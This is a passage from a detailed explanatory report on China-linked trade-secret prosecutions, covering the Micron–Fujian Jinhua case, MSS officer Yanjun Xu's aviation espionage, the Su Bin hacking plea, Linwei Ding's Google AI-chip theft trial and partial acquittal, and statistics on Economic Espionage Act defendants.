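Jinhua welcomed the ruling and said it had always operated within the law and respected intellectual property, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news service. Writing for China's state broadcaster, Blankenship (2024) argued in *Fujian Jinhua verdict speaks to DOJ's self-defeating practices* that the verdict showed American theft cases against Chinese entities to have "little merit". He did not mention that UMC had pleaded guilty in the same case. The verdict clears Jinhua of the charges, but UMC's admission that it used Micron's files still stands.

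Lawyers not involved in the case have been more careful. Nall, Roper and Gogia (2024), in *When Trade Secret Protection And Nat'l Security Converge*, call the outcome a "complete acquittal", which is true of Jinhua but not of every defendant. The casebook chapter *Micron versus UMC and Fujian Jinhua* (2025) refers to the "alleged theft" of Micron's secrets, which is fair to Jinhua but understates what UMC admitted.

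Many retellings make the opposite mistake and treat the theft by Jinhua as a fact. When officials unsealed the indictment, Attorney General Jeff Sessions cited it among cases that "have shown" Chinese economic espionage to be rising rapidly, according to the US Department of Justice's *PRC State-Owned Company, Taiwan Company, and Three Individuals Charged With Economic Espionage* (2018). No court had yet heard any of the evidence. President Trump kept the qualification when he told the UN General Assembly in 2019 that a Chinese state-owned company had "allegedly" stolen designs worth up to $8.7 billion, but he used the top of the grand jury's range. In 2020 Saleem, in *Micron (NASDAQ: MU) Finds Vindication*, reported that a Taiwanese court had agreed that engineers stole the secrets for a state-backed Chinese company.

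The Justice Department's announcements of the charges and of UMC's plea are still online. Both are marked as updated in February 2025, a year after the acquittal. Neither mentions the acquittal, though a general notice warns that the archived information may be outdated. A reader who finds only the plea announcement will learn that the plea "points this case towards trial against Fujian Jinhua in 2021", but not how the trial ended.

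The case is also starting to come up in discussions of newer allegations. In September 2026 Micron sued YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Micron claims that YMTC hired its engineers and patented what they knew. Tom's Hardware's *Micron lawsuit claims sanctioned Chinese memory maker YMTC poached its engineers* suggested that YMTC and another Chinese company might be attacking Micron in court to avoid the "destiny" of Fujian Jinhua, which lost its suppliers and later won its trial. The outcome of that trial can't support Micron's claims against YMTC, which are still unproven.

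An accurate short citation would say that UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to trade-secret theft after former Micron employees brought it confidential files, that it had used one of those files in developing memory for the state-owned Fujian Jinhua, and that a US judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The case counts as a proven theft by departing employees, and as one linked to China because Jinhua was the intended customer, but not as a theft for which a court has held a Chinese state company responsible. Cases against Chinese state companies rarely reach an American court. The prosecution of another state-owned group, Pangang, ended in 2026 when the government dropped the charges mid-trial, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

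## What did Chinese intelligence officers do in the aerospace cases?

Officers of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) spent years trying to get jet-engine technology from Western companies. In 2021 an American jury convicted one of them, Yanjun Xu, of conspiring and attempting to steal it. Xu worked for the Chinese state, whereas no court has found that the state directed the thefts at Apple or Micron.

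Two other aerospace cases suggest state involvement, though less certainly. In 2018 a grand jury charged two of Xu's colleagues, along with hackers and company insiders, over the alleged theft of technology for a turbofan, the type of jet engine that powers most airliners. None of them is known to have stood trial. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft.

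### Invitations to give a talk

Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu province branch. His job was to obtain foreign military and commercial aviation technology. The fullest public account of his work is *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the opinion in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his conviction.

Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and other officers invited engineers and managers from foreign aviation companies to give presentations in China. They arranged the visits with specialists from state-owned aviation companies and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before a visit, Xu told the specialists which technology he wanted. The specialists met the guest, then assessed how valuable the information was and decided what to ask for next. Xu paid for the guest's travel and, after the talk, a fee.

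He often introduced himself as "Qu Hui", a director of the Jiangsu Provincial Association for Science and Technology, and he generally targeted people with connections to China. They worked for companies including Honeywell and Boeing in the United States, the French engine maker Safran and the aircraft-parts company Stork Fokker.

Guests had little reason to be suspicious at first. *The Spy's Diary* (Robertson and Bennett, 2022) reports that Arthur Gau, a Honeywell engineer nearing retirement, had travelled from Phoenix several times to speak at the Nanjing university. The head of a laboratory there that studied helicopter design had first invited him. Over time, he heard more and more from a man he knew as Little Zha, who had a vague administrative role at the university. This may have been Zha Rong, one of the MSS officers who helped Xu recruit visitors.

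The talks also gave the officers access to the guests' computers. While officers took the guests to dinner, Xu and his colleagues hacked or copied the computers the guests had left in their hotel rooms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

Xu also looked for recruits inside the United States. In January 2014 he registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago, as an MSS agent. Xu later gave Ji the names of at least nine people in America to try to recruit, and Ji sent back reports on their backgrounds. Ji joined the US Army in 2016, and a Chicago jury convicted him in 2022 of working for the MSS under Xu's direction. His case helps to explain how Xu found people to approach, though it shouldn't be counted as a technology theft.

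### The approach to a GE engineer

David Zheng worked for GE Aviation in Cincinnati, where he specialized in the fan blades at the front of jet engines, which GE makes from a light, layered composite instead of metal. In March 2017 a man calling himself Chen Feng contacted him through LinkedIn. Chen said he ran the Nanjing university's international exchange office, and he suggested a talk on composite materials in aircraft engines. Zheng agreed to speak that May, during a trip to see his family. He told Chen that an agreement with GE barred him from discussing his work or sharing confidential information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation.

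On 25 May Zheng loaded five GE documents onto his personal laptop and drove to Detroit to catch a flight to China, according to Axios' *1 big read* (2019). GE had not authorized him to download the documents, which were training materials, and exporting them required a licence. In China, Chen introduced him to "Qu Hui" and paid him $3,500 for his travel and the talk. Zheng understood that the money came from Qu, who told him he was welcome to return to give more talks.

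The FBI began to investigate the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. He then communicated with Chen and Xu at the FBI's direction, and the Justice Department says that agents took over the messages and posed as him. GE supplied material to send.

In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information. He received a two-page document, sent with GE's approval and marked as containing proprietary information. In February he asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work computer and gave step-by-step instructions for making one. He also sent a list of "domestic requirements", meaning things that engineers in China wanted to know. After receiving the directory, he asked Zheng to download files and bring them to a meeting.

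Xu wanted Zheng to return to China, where American agents could not have arrested Xu. Zheng said GE was sending him to Europe that spring instead, and Xu agreed to meet him there. Xu asked Zheng to bring his GE computer and to copy the files to a portable drive beforehand. When Zheng insisted on Belgium, Xu suggested a coffee shop where other GE employees would not see them.

Belgian police arrested Xu and another MSS officer on 1 April 2018, at the FBI's request. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards, a card reader and an empty hard drive. He also had photographs of Zheng and his family, and a handwritten note with a diagram and detailed questions about GE's fan blades. The police seized four phones, but someone wiped one of them remotely soon after the arrest. Belgium later extradited Xu to the United States, where he became the first extradited Chinese intelligence officer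 to stand trial.

### What Xu did and did not obtain

By the time Xu asked for GE's design files, the FBI controlled what he received. He got the two-page document and the directory, but was arrested at the meeting where he expected to get the rest. The appeal opinion cites no evidence that he obtained the fan design, which the Justice Department said no other company in the world had been able to duplicate.

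It is less clear what Xu got from the 2017 visit. When he asked Zheng to bring the GE computer, he said the files Zheng had already provided contained "pretty good stuff". He may have meant the two-page document or something from Zheng's first trip. The Justice Department's account of computers copied in hotel rooms does not mention Zheng's laptop, so we cannot tell from it whether Xu's colleagues copied the five training documents.

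The jury did not have to decide whether any theft succeeded, because prosecutors charged Xu only with conspiracies and attempts. Some news reports blur the difference between attempted and completed theft. Fortune (2022) wrote that Xu was convicted of trying to steal secrets from several companies, "including the theft of" the engine fan technology. He was convicted of attempting that theft, so the case counts as a proven attempt to take GE's technology, not a proven loss.

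### The verdict and the sentence

The jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu on all four counts on 5 November 2021. Two were for conspiracies from 2013 to 2018, one to commit economic espionage and the other to steal trade secrets. The other two were for attempting the same offences against GE in 2017 and 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes*, implies five counts, which appears to be an error.

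Xu's defence at trial was that he had only wanted public information, but someone collecting published papers would not have needed the secrecy that prosecutors described. They pointed to the false name, his advice that Zheng should not send sensitive material from his GE email address, and his cover story in Europe, where he posed as an employee of a technology information centre in Nanjing.

At his sentencing in November 2022, he still claimed to be "just an ordinary Chinese citizen", according to KOAA's *Chinese spy sentenced to 20 years in federal prison* (2022). Prosecutors asked for 25 years, while his lawyers argued that the nearly five he had already served were enough. Judge Timothy Black gave him 20 years: the 15-year maximum for economic espionage and 5 more for the trade-secret counts.

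The length of Xu's sentence depended partly on how much money he had meant GE to lose. Court officials proposed a range of $65 million to $150 million, based on GE's estimate that developing one engine costs $107 million. Xu's lawyers said the figure should be zero because any future loss was speculative. The judge instead assumed that a Chinese engine would take 1 per cent of GE's commercial engine business for a single year. He reached a figure of $50,094,000, which implies that the business made annual profits of about $5 billion. This is a deliberately low estimate of an intended loss, and it doesn't belong in a total of what China has stolen because GE did not lose the money.

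### The appeal

The court rejected all three parts of Xu's appeal on 24 July 2024. The published opinion, Davis (2024), in *United States v. Yanjun Xu*, is an amended version dated 30 August.

Xu's lawyers first argued that each conspiracy count combined separate schemes, such as the lecture invitations of 2013 and 2014 and the approach to Zheng in 2017. They said some jurors might have convicted him over one scheme and some over another, although a verdict must be unanimous. The judges replied that the crime of conspiracy is the agreement itself, and that one agreement to steal aviation secrets can cover several targets. The jurors had to agree that it existed and that Xu had joined it, but not on which particular acts he had carried out.

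The second argument concerned James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, who testified for the prosecution. He described a "recruitment cycle" that he said all intelligence services follow, and he placed Xu's request for the GE computer at the stage where a recruit starts to produce secrets. Under the rules of evidence, an expert may not tell a jury what a defendant intended. The judges held that Olson had only compared Xu's behaviour with how spies normally work, and they also noted that the trial judge had told jurors to ignore any opinion from Olson about Xu's intent.

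Xu's lawyers also objected to the loss calculation and to the length of the sentence, citing shorter ones in other trade-secret cases, such as the four years given to Hanjuan Jin, the Motorola engineer. The judges answered that those defendants were insiders who stole from their own employers, while Xu was a spy who had targeted several foreign companies over five years. He had also supervised others and had not pleaded guilty.

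### The prisoner exchange

In November 2024 President Biden cut Xu's 20-year sentence to the time already served, a little over six and a half years, on condition that Xu leave the United States and never return. The order, *Executive Grant of Clemency* (Biden, 2024), gives the national interest as the reason but does not mention an exchange. Fox News dates the order to 22 November.

Biden granted clemency to Xu, Ji Chaoqun and a third Chinese national, Jin Shanlin, to secure the release of three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*. The Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, flew home on 27 November. Beijing said the next day that the United States had returned four people, at least three of them Chinese citizens held for "political purposes" (Madhani and Lee, *China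 releases 3 Americans in swap*, 2024). It did not name them, but press reports identified Xu as one of the four (Radio Free Asia, *Beijing tests bilateral waters with US prisoner exchange*, 2024).

The clemency order and press reports make it very likely that Xu is back in China. Biden shortened his sentence but did not pardon him, so his conviction stands. Biden also required him to give up any legal challenge to it. The Justice Department's sentencing announcement, last updated in February 2025, still quotes a prosecutor's prediction that Xu would "spend decades in federal prison".

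### The turbofan indictment

In October 2018, the month Xu arrived in Ohio, a grand jury in San Diego charged ten people with computer crimes. They included Zha Rong and Chai Meng, officers in the MSS's Jiangsu office who the Sixth Circuit later said had helped Xu. Five others were hackers who allegedly worked for that office, and two worked for a French aerospace manufacturer at its site in Suzhou, also in Jiangsu. The tenth, a friend of one of the hackers, faced only a separate hacking charge.

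The indictment, published by the US Department of Justice, lists 13 companies that the group allegedly broke into between January 2010 and May 2015. The main target was a turbofan that the French manufacturer was developing with an American partner while a Chinese state-owned company worked on a comparable engine. The indictment does not name the French company, but it was almost certainly Safran, since Davis's opinion refers to "the Safran hacking" as part of the case against Xu.

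The hackers allegedly began with Capstone Turbine, a small gas-turbine maker in Los Angeles. They created an account on its email server to test a fraudulent message, planted malware on its website to infect visitors, and registered a lookalike web address that swapped two letters of "turbine". At an Arizona company that made parts for the turbofan, one of them compressed confidential files into one package on the company's server, ready to copy out. Liu Chunliang, who coordinated several of the hackers, had earlier explained how to do this with less risk of detection.

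Chinese intelligence officers used an insider to break into the French company. In November 2013 an MSS officer told Tian Xi, a product manager in Suzhou, that he would bring him "the horse", meaning a Trojan horse, or malware disguised as something harmless. He asked Tian to take the visiting Frenchmen out to dinner that night so that the officer could pretend to bump into them. On 25 January 2014 Tian infected a company laptop from a USB stick and texted, "The horse was planted this morning."

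The laptop soon contacted an internet address the hackers controlled, and American investigators warned the French authorities. The company then asked Gu Gen, its head of IT and security in Suzhou, who was allegedly also working for the MSS, to look into the address. The officer passed the company's question to Chai, and within hours someone had deleted the address. Later that year the hackers used one of the French company's own web pages to infect an Oregon parts supplier, which found and removed the malware in May 2015.

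These charges allege hacking in addition to the methods in Xu's case, and an insider who was in a position to warn the thieves about the investigation. They are unproven, on the second rung of the ladder of proof, and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called them groundless. The U.S. Department of Justice's summary, *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, presents the break-ins as established facts and mentions the presumption of innocence only near the end.

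Xu's trial lends the charges some support. Jurors heard evidence that in 2013 he had directed an insider at a French engine maker's site in China to plant malware on a colleague's computer, and had monitored the cover-up. The unnamed officer who handled Tian was therefore probably Xu. But his conviction doesn't prove the French break-in, because the jurors did not have to agree that any particular act took place. The San Diego grand jury charged hacking offences, not economic espionage. The hacking offences require proof of unauthorized access to computers, but not proof that the stolen data were trade secrets or that the Chinese government stood to benefit.

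### Su Bin and the military aircraft files

Su Bin, who worked in the aviation business in China, pleaded guilty in March 2016. He admitted conspiring with two people in China between 2008 and 2014 to break into the networks of American defence contractors, including Boeing. They sought data on the C-17, a large military transport plane, and certain fighter jets.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’* describes how Su and the hackers divided the work. Su emailed the hackers advice about which people, companies and technologies to target. Once inside a network, a hacker sent Su lists of accessible files, and Su picked which to steal. He then translated some of them into Chinese, and the conspirators wrote reports on the value of what they had taken. Hackers who can't tell which drawings are important need someone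 like Su, just as Xu needed specialists in Nanjing.

Su's guilty plea establishes the theft, but its size is less certain. According to Courthouse News, the figure of 630,000 C-17 files, totaling 65 gigabytes, comes from the criminal complaint. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations repeated the number as fact after the plea, but the two government announcements of Su's plea and sentence do not give a number of files.

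It is also unclear whether the Chinese state ordered the hacking. The US government called the two hackers Chinese military officers, but analysts noticed in 2016 that the plea agreement did not blame Beijing. One analyst, Jeffrey Carr, thought the officers were "moonlighting", according to TechNewsWorld. Su admitted that he acted for money and wanted to sell the data.

The strongest evidence against Carr's view came out at sentencing that July. The conspirators had addressed reports on what they stole to the Second Department of the Chinese military's General Staff, its intelligence arm, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*. A state body was therefore an intended customer. This doesn't establish that it commissioned the hacking, because people who sell stolen data might well write to a buyer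 they hope to attract.

Su received 46 months in prison for conspiring to gain unauthorized access to computers and to export military data illegally. He pleaded guilty, so his case is on the third rung. But it concerns military data and falls outside the Economic Espionage Act, so it doesn't belong in a count of prosecuted trade-secret thefts.

### Why the proof of state direction is strong, and rare

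Xu was a government officer who had kept records of his own work, whereas in most China-linked cases prosecutors have to infer the state's role from a company's ownership or a government plan for an industry. Bradley Hull, an investigator on the case, recalled in The CyberWire's *SpyCast 6.16.26* (2026) that Xu had backed up his iPhone to iCloud for years. The backups held more than five terabytes of data, including his MSS employee evaluation form and what amounted to a diary of meetings with sources.

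Few investigations could produce evidence like this, because an MSS officer can usually stay in China and let his recruits come to him. Xu left only because he believed that Zheng could not travel there. The FBI also needed an engineer who would cooperate, an employer willing to provide bait and a European country willing to make the arrest.

Zheng copied five documents to a laptop before a family visit to China and accepted $3,500 from a man who said he worked for a university. If prosecutors had charged him on those facts alone, the public record would have shown no sign of an intelligence service, and his case would have looked much like those of the Apple engineers. Some cases that appear to involve only an insider may therefore also have involved an intelligence officer, though nobody can tell from the court records how many.

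The aerospace cases are also not independent examples of how the whole ministry behaves. Xu, Ji and the officers in the turbofan indictment all belonged to the same provincial network, and Su's contacts were in the military. Olson told the jury that the MSS uses expert exchanges more widely to recruit foreigners, but the detailed evidence comes from one office in Jiangsu whose officers were looking for aviation technology.

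## What did the trial of a Google engineer prove?

At Yanjun Xu's trial, prosecutors could show jurors an intelligence officer's own records. They had nothing comparable against Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied thousands of pages about Google's AI computing systems while pursuing opportunities at Chinese start-ups. They charged him with economic espionage too. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of economic espionage and left the theft convictions in place. Both sides are appealing.

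### What Ding copied

Ding, also known as Leon, moved to the United States in 2010 to study for a master's degree. He worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019. At Google he helped develop supercomputing data centres, which link thousands of chips so they can train a large AI model together.

The engineer began copying documents in the spring of 2022. He moved text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. NDTV Profit reported that the original indictment dated the first upload to 21 May 2022 and the last to 2 May 2023. At trial, prosecutors said the period ended in April 2023.

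Reports of how much the engineer took vary. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 files, while the grand jury that expanded the charges in February 2025 alleged more than 1,000. The government's later total was 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that prosecutors claimed 105 of those documents were trade secrets. The convictions therefore cover at most 105 documents, and the larger figures describe everything he copied.

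The secrets fell into seven categories, all concerning the hardware and software used to train and run AI models. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its systems built on graphics processors, the more common type of AI chip. They also included the software that lets chips communicate, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. None of the categories in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* includes model weights. According to Reuters, some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing and to reduce its dependence on Nvidia.

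### The start-ups and the talent programme

Around June 2022, soon after the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company. He visited the company late that year and began joining meetings with investors around December. By early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, with himself as chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about either company.

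In November 2023 Ding pitched his start-up in Beijing at the Demo Day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds new companies, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). A company document he circulated that month mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand "cards", or AI chips, and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could do this.

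Late in 2023 the engineer applied to a government-backed "talent programme" in Shanghai. Such programmes offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who bring knowledge from abroad. He wrote that his product would help bring China's computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to help two bodies controlled by the Chinese government develop an AI supercomputer and custom AI chips. These plans were the main evidence linking him to the state, and their dates later decided the outcome of the espionage counts.

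While Ding was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern swiped his badge at Google's offices to make it look as though Ding was at work. Ding also lied to an investigator about whether he had Google documents on his personal computer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own laptop. Google locked him out of its network late that year, after learning that he had presented his start-up to potential investors in China.

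### The trial

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* describes how the grand jury expanded the case to 14 counts in February 2025. The new indictment charged him with both theft and economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. The two charges differed only in whom Ding meant to benefit.

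Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before trial. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria indicated that he would probably let them stand, though he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Letting a charge go to trial does not settle whether the evidence supports it.

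At trial, prosecutors linked the copying to Ding's work on the start-up. They said he uploaded more Google documents when investors in China wanted more technical detail. Their expert witnesses testified that the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

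The defence argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect them. More than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and some of the information had already appeared in patents. Apple, by contrast, limited knowledge of its car project to about 5,000 people. The argument was serious, but the jury rejected it and Chhabria later upheld the theft verdicts.

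Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo also told the jurors that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Even if that is true, it is no defence to theft, because the crime is complete when someone takes a secret with the required intent, whether or not anyone uses it. The convictions don't establish that Zhisuan built anything from the files or that anyone in China received them, and the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict does not mention a transfer to another person.

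The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI called it the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". That was accurate on the day, but the conviction on those charges lasted less than seven months.

### Why the judge acquitted him of espionage

Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria first rejected his claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*). He left the espionage counts for a later ruling.

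For those counts, prosecutors had to prove that Ding knew or intended, when he committed the theft, that it would benefit the Chinese state. If a man takes a painting from his employer's office in April and offers it to a museum in October, he is guilty of theft. But the offer shows that he stole the painting for the museum only if there is some reason to think he had the museum in mind in April.

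Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023. Their evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from September to December 2023, at least four months after the uploads ended. Chhabria asked whether a rational jury could conclude from this later evidence, beyond a reasonable doubt, that Ding had the same aim while he was copying.

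Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, argued that Ding had planned all along to make his company succeed by working with the Chinese government, and that a jury could date the plan to May 2022. Judge Chhabria called this a "real stretch" at a hearing in June. In his ruling of 20 August, he wrote that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, he wrote, the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

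Ding's methods also counted against a long-standing plan. Chhabria called them "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. If a man improvises, what he does in October is weak evidence of what he wanted the year before, and Ding had begun by discussing a job at someone else's start-up.

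Prosecutors had a second way to connect the act with the intent. Ding downloaded the files to his laptop in December 2023, when he was already seeking government support, so the two would coincide if that download was itself a theft. The Economic Espionage Act lists downloading among the ways to commit the offence. Molly Priedeman, another prosecutor, argued that the uploads and the download were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets and the same goal.

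Chhabria doubted this, because the theft was already complete by April. His simpler objection was that prosecutors had never told the jury that the December download was a theft. A judge ruling on an acquittal has to assess the case the jurors heard, so prosecutors can't rely afterwards on a theory they left out. Fondo said prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences".

Chhabria ruled only on what Ding knew or intended from May 2022 to April 2023, not on whether he ever meant to help the Chinese state. Chhabria also seemed unimpressed by the later evidence, but a plan to sell a supercomputer to a state body might well count as a plan to benefit it, since the benefit need not take any particular form. If prosecutors had built the espionage counts around the download, the jury's verdict would have been much harder to overturn.

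Judges seldom overrule a jury in this way. Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*). The jurors heard about the uploads, the start-ups and the talent programme within a few days of one another, and they may have confused the dates.

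### The sentence

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan was defunct, that he might be deported, and that no technology company would trust him again.

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day and two years of supervised release. He said the guideline range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the offence was. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". That is hard to reconcile with "disorganized and feeble" unless the first description refers to the copying, which went on steadily for almost a year, and the second to Ding's attempts to profit from it, which came to little.

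Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint, relaying the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, gives the fine as $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

Ding's guideline range was at most six months, while prosecutors asked for nearly six years. The gap probably reflects a dispute over the value of the loss. The guidelines for theft depend heavily on the loss a defendant caused or intended, as they did for Xu. A range as low as Ding's suggests that Chhabria put little or no value on the loss. Ding's lawyers had called the government's case for a long sentence speculative.

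Engineers in similar cases have received both longer and shorter sentences than Ding. Anthony Levandowski, who pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google's self-driving car programme, got 18 months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, though his case had no link to China. Peter Kisang Kim, a former Broadcom engineer, consulted the company's secrets while working for a Chinese start-up and got eight months, according to the Justice Department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Prosecutors proved more about Kim's use of trade secrets than about Ding's, but Kim pleaded guilty and Ding went to trial.

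### The appeals

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

Prosecutors could not appeal Fujian Jinhua's acquittal, but a jury had convicted Ding, so the appeal judges could restore its verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. The standard favours the government in one respect, because the judges must read the evidence in the way most helpful to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. But they will also have to decide whether they can consider the December download, which prosecutors did not present to the jury as a theft.

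The theft counts have passed the trial judge's review, the fourth rung on the ladder of proof, and are now on appeal. The espionage counts failed that review, and only the appeal could reinstate them.

### The sanctions

On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected to Ding. They are Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's investment management company in Beijing, two MiraclePlus venture funds and a related management partnership, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *美制裁中國籍前Google工程師相關公司 北京促撤回措施*.

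The legal basis is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which lets the U.S. government punish foreign people and companies over the theft of American trade secrets. The government first used the act in February 2026, against a Russian broker, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Sanctions under the act do not require a trial, and the thefts need not benefit a foreign government.

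The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" on or after 5 January 2023. That period excludes the first seven months of Ding's uploads but includes the later ones, as well as the December download if it counts as a theft. The department cited the jury's verdict on the seven theft counts and said that Ding had acted for himself and for technology companies in China. The sanctions therefore rest on the part of the verdict that survived and add no evidence that the Chinese state was involved.

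The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. According to the State Department, MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. An investor can do that without knowing where a founder got his ideas, although Ding's boasts about replicating Google's platform might have prompted questions. No court has considered what MiraclePlus knew. The sanctions also matter more to MiraclePlus, which still has a business to lose, than to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers describe as defunct.

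China's commerce ministry objected on 20 October and said that the country's progress in AI had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets. It threatened unspecified "necessary measures".

### Was it a theft for China?

The theft was serious whoever stood to gain from it. One employee with ordinary access copied detailed plans for some of the world's most advanced AI computing systems for almost a year, and was preparing to compete with Google's technology while Google paid him. An AI company would have reason to worry about such an employee even if he had never met a Chinese official and was leaving for a start-up in California.

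The acquittal matters more for predicting thefts than for judging their consequences. If Zhisuan had succeeded, China would have gained computing capacity, which Ding had named as a goal in his application for government money, so some people would say the acquittal makes little practical difference. But a government that wants a secret can send one recruiter after another until somebody succeeds, as Xu's office tried to do with aviation engineers, while an engineer who wants to get rich has to decide to steal on his own. Ding's case is evidence about how often employees do that, and so far it belongs with the Apple cases in this respect, not with Xu's.

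Anyone who cites Ding as proof that Beijing steals AI secrets is therefore relying on a verdict that the trial judge has set aside. When Aschenbrenner cited the case in 2024, Ding was only a defendant, and when Senators Banks and Grassley cited it in April 2026, the espionage verdict still stood. None of them could have known the outcome, but people still repeat claims made before the judge's ruling.

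Some later accounts also get basic facts wrong. A few say that Ding pleaded guilty, which he never did. UDN's report on the sanctions says he allegedly moved more than 2,000 pages to his cloud account in the two weeks before he resigned. This mistakenly combines the uploads of 2022 and 2023 with the December download. If he had taken the files then, prosecutors could have placed the theft in the same months as his approach to the Chinese government.

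## Who is charged, and how often do the charges hold?

A database of prosecutions would list Linwei Ding as one more engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, and a user might not notice that the espionage counts against him failed. Researchers have built several such databases, and they broadly agree that people with Chinese names have made up about half of those charged under the Economic Espionage Act since 2009. They also broadly agree that charges against this group fail more often than charges against other people, but they disagree about the reason.

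### Two counts of cases under the act

*Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim, 2021) gives the most detailed figures on defendants' treatment. Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, produced the study with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. He searched the federal courts' electronic records for cases charged under the act from 1996 to 2020 and found 276 defendants in 190 cases. Court files rarely give a defendant's race, so he sorted defendants by name. He counted 137 Western names (including Hispanic ones), 104 Chinese, 25 from elsewhere in Asia, and 10 that were Arabic or unclear.

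Prosecutors alleged that 46 per cent of these defendants stole for someone in China and 42 per cent for someone in the United States. People of Chinese descent were 16 per cent of defendants up to 2008 and have been the majority since 2009.

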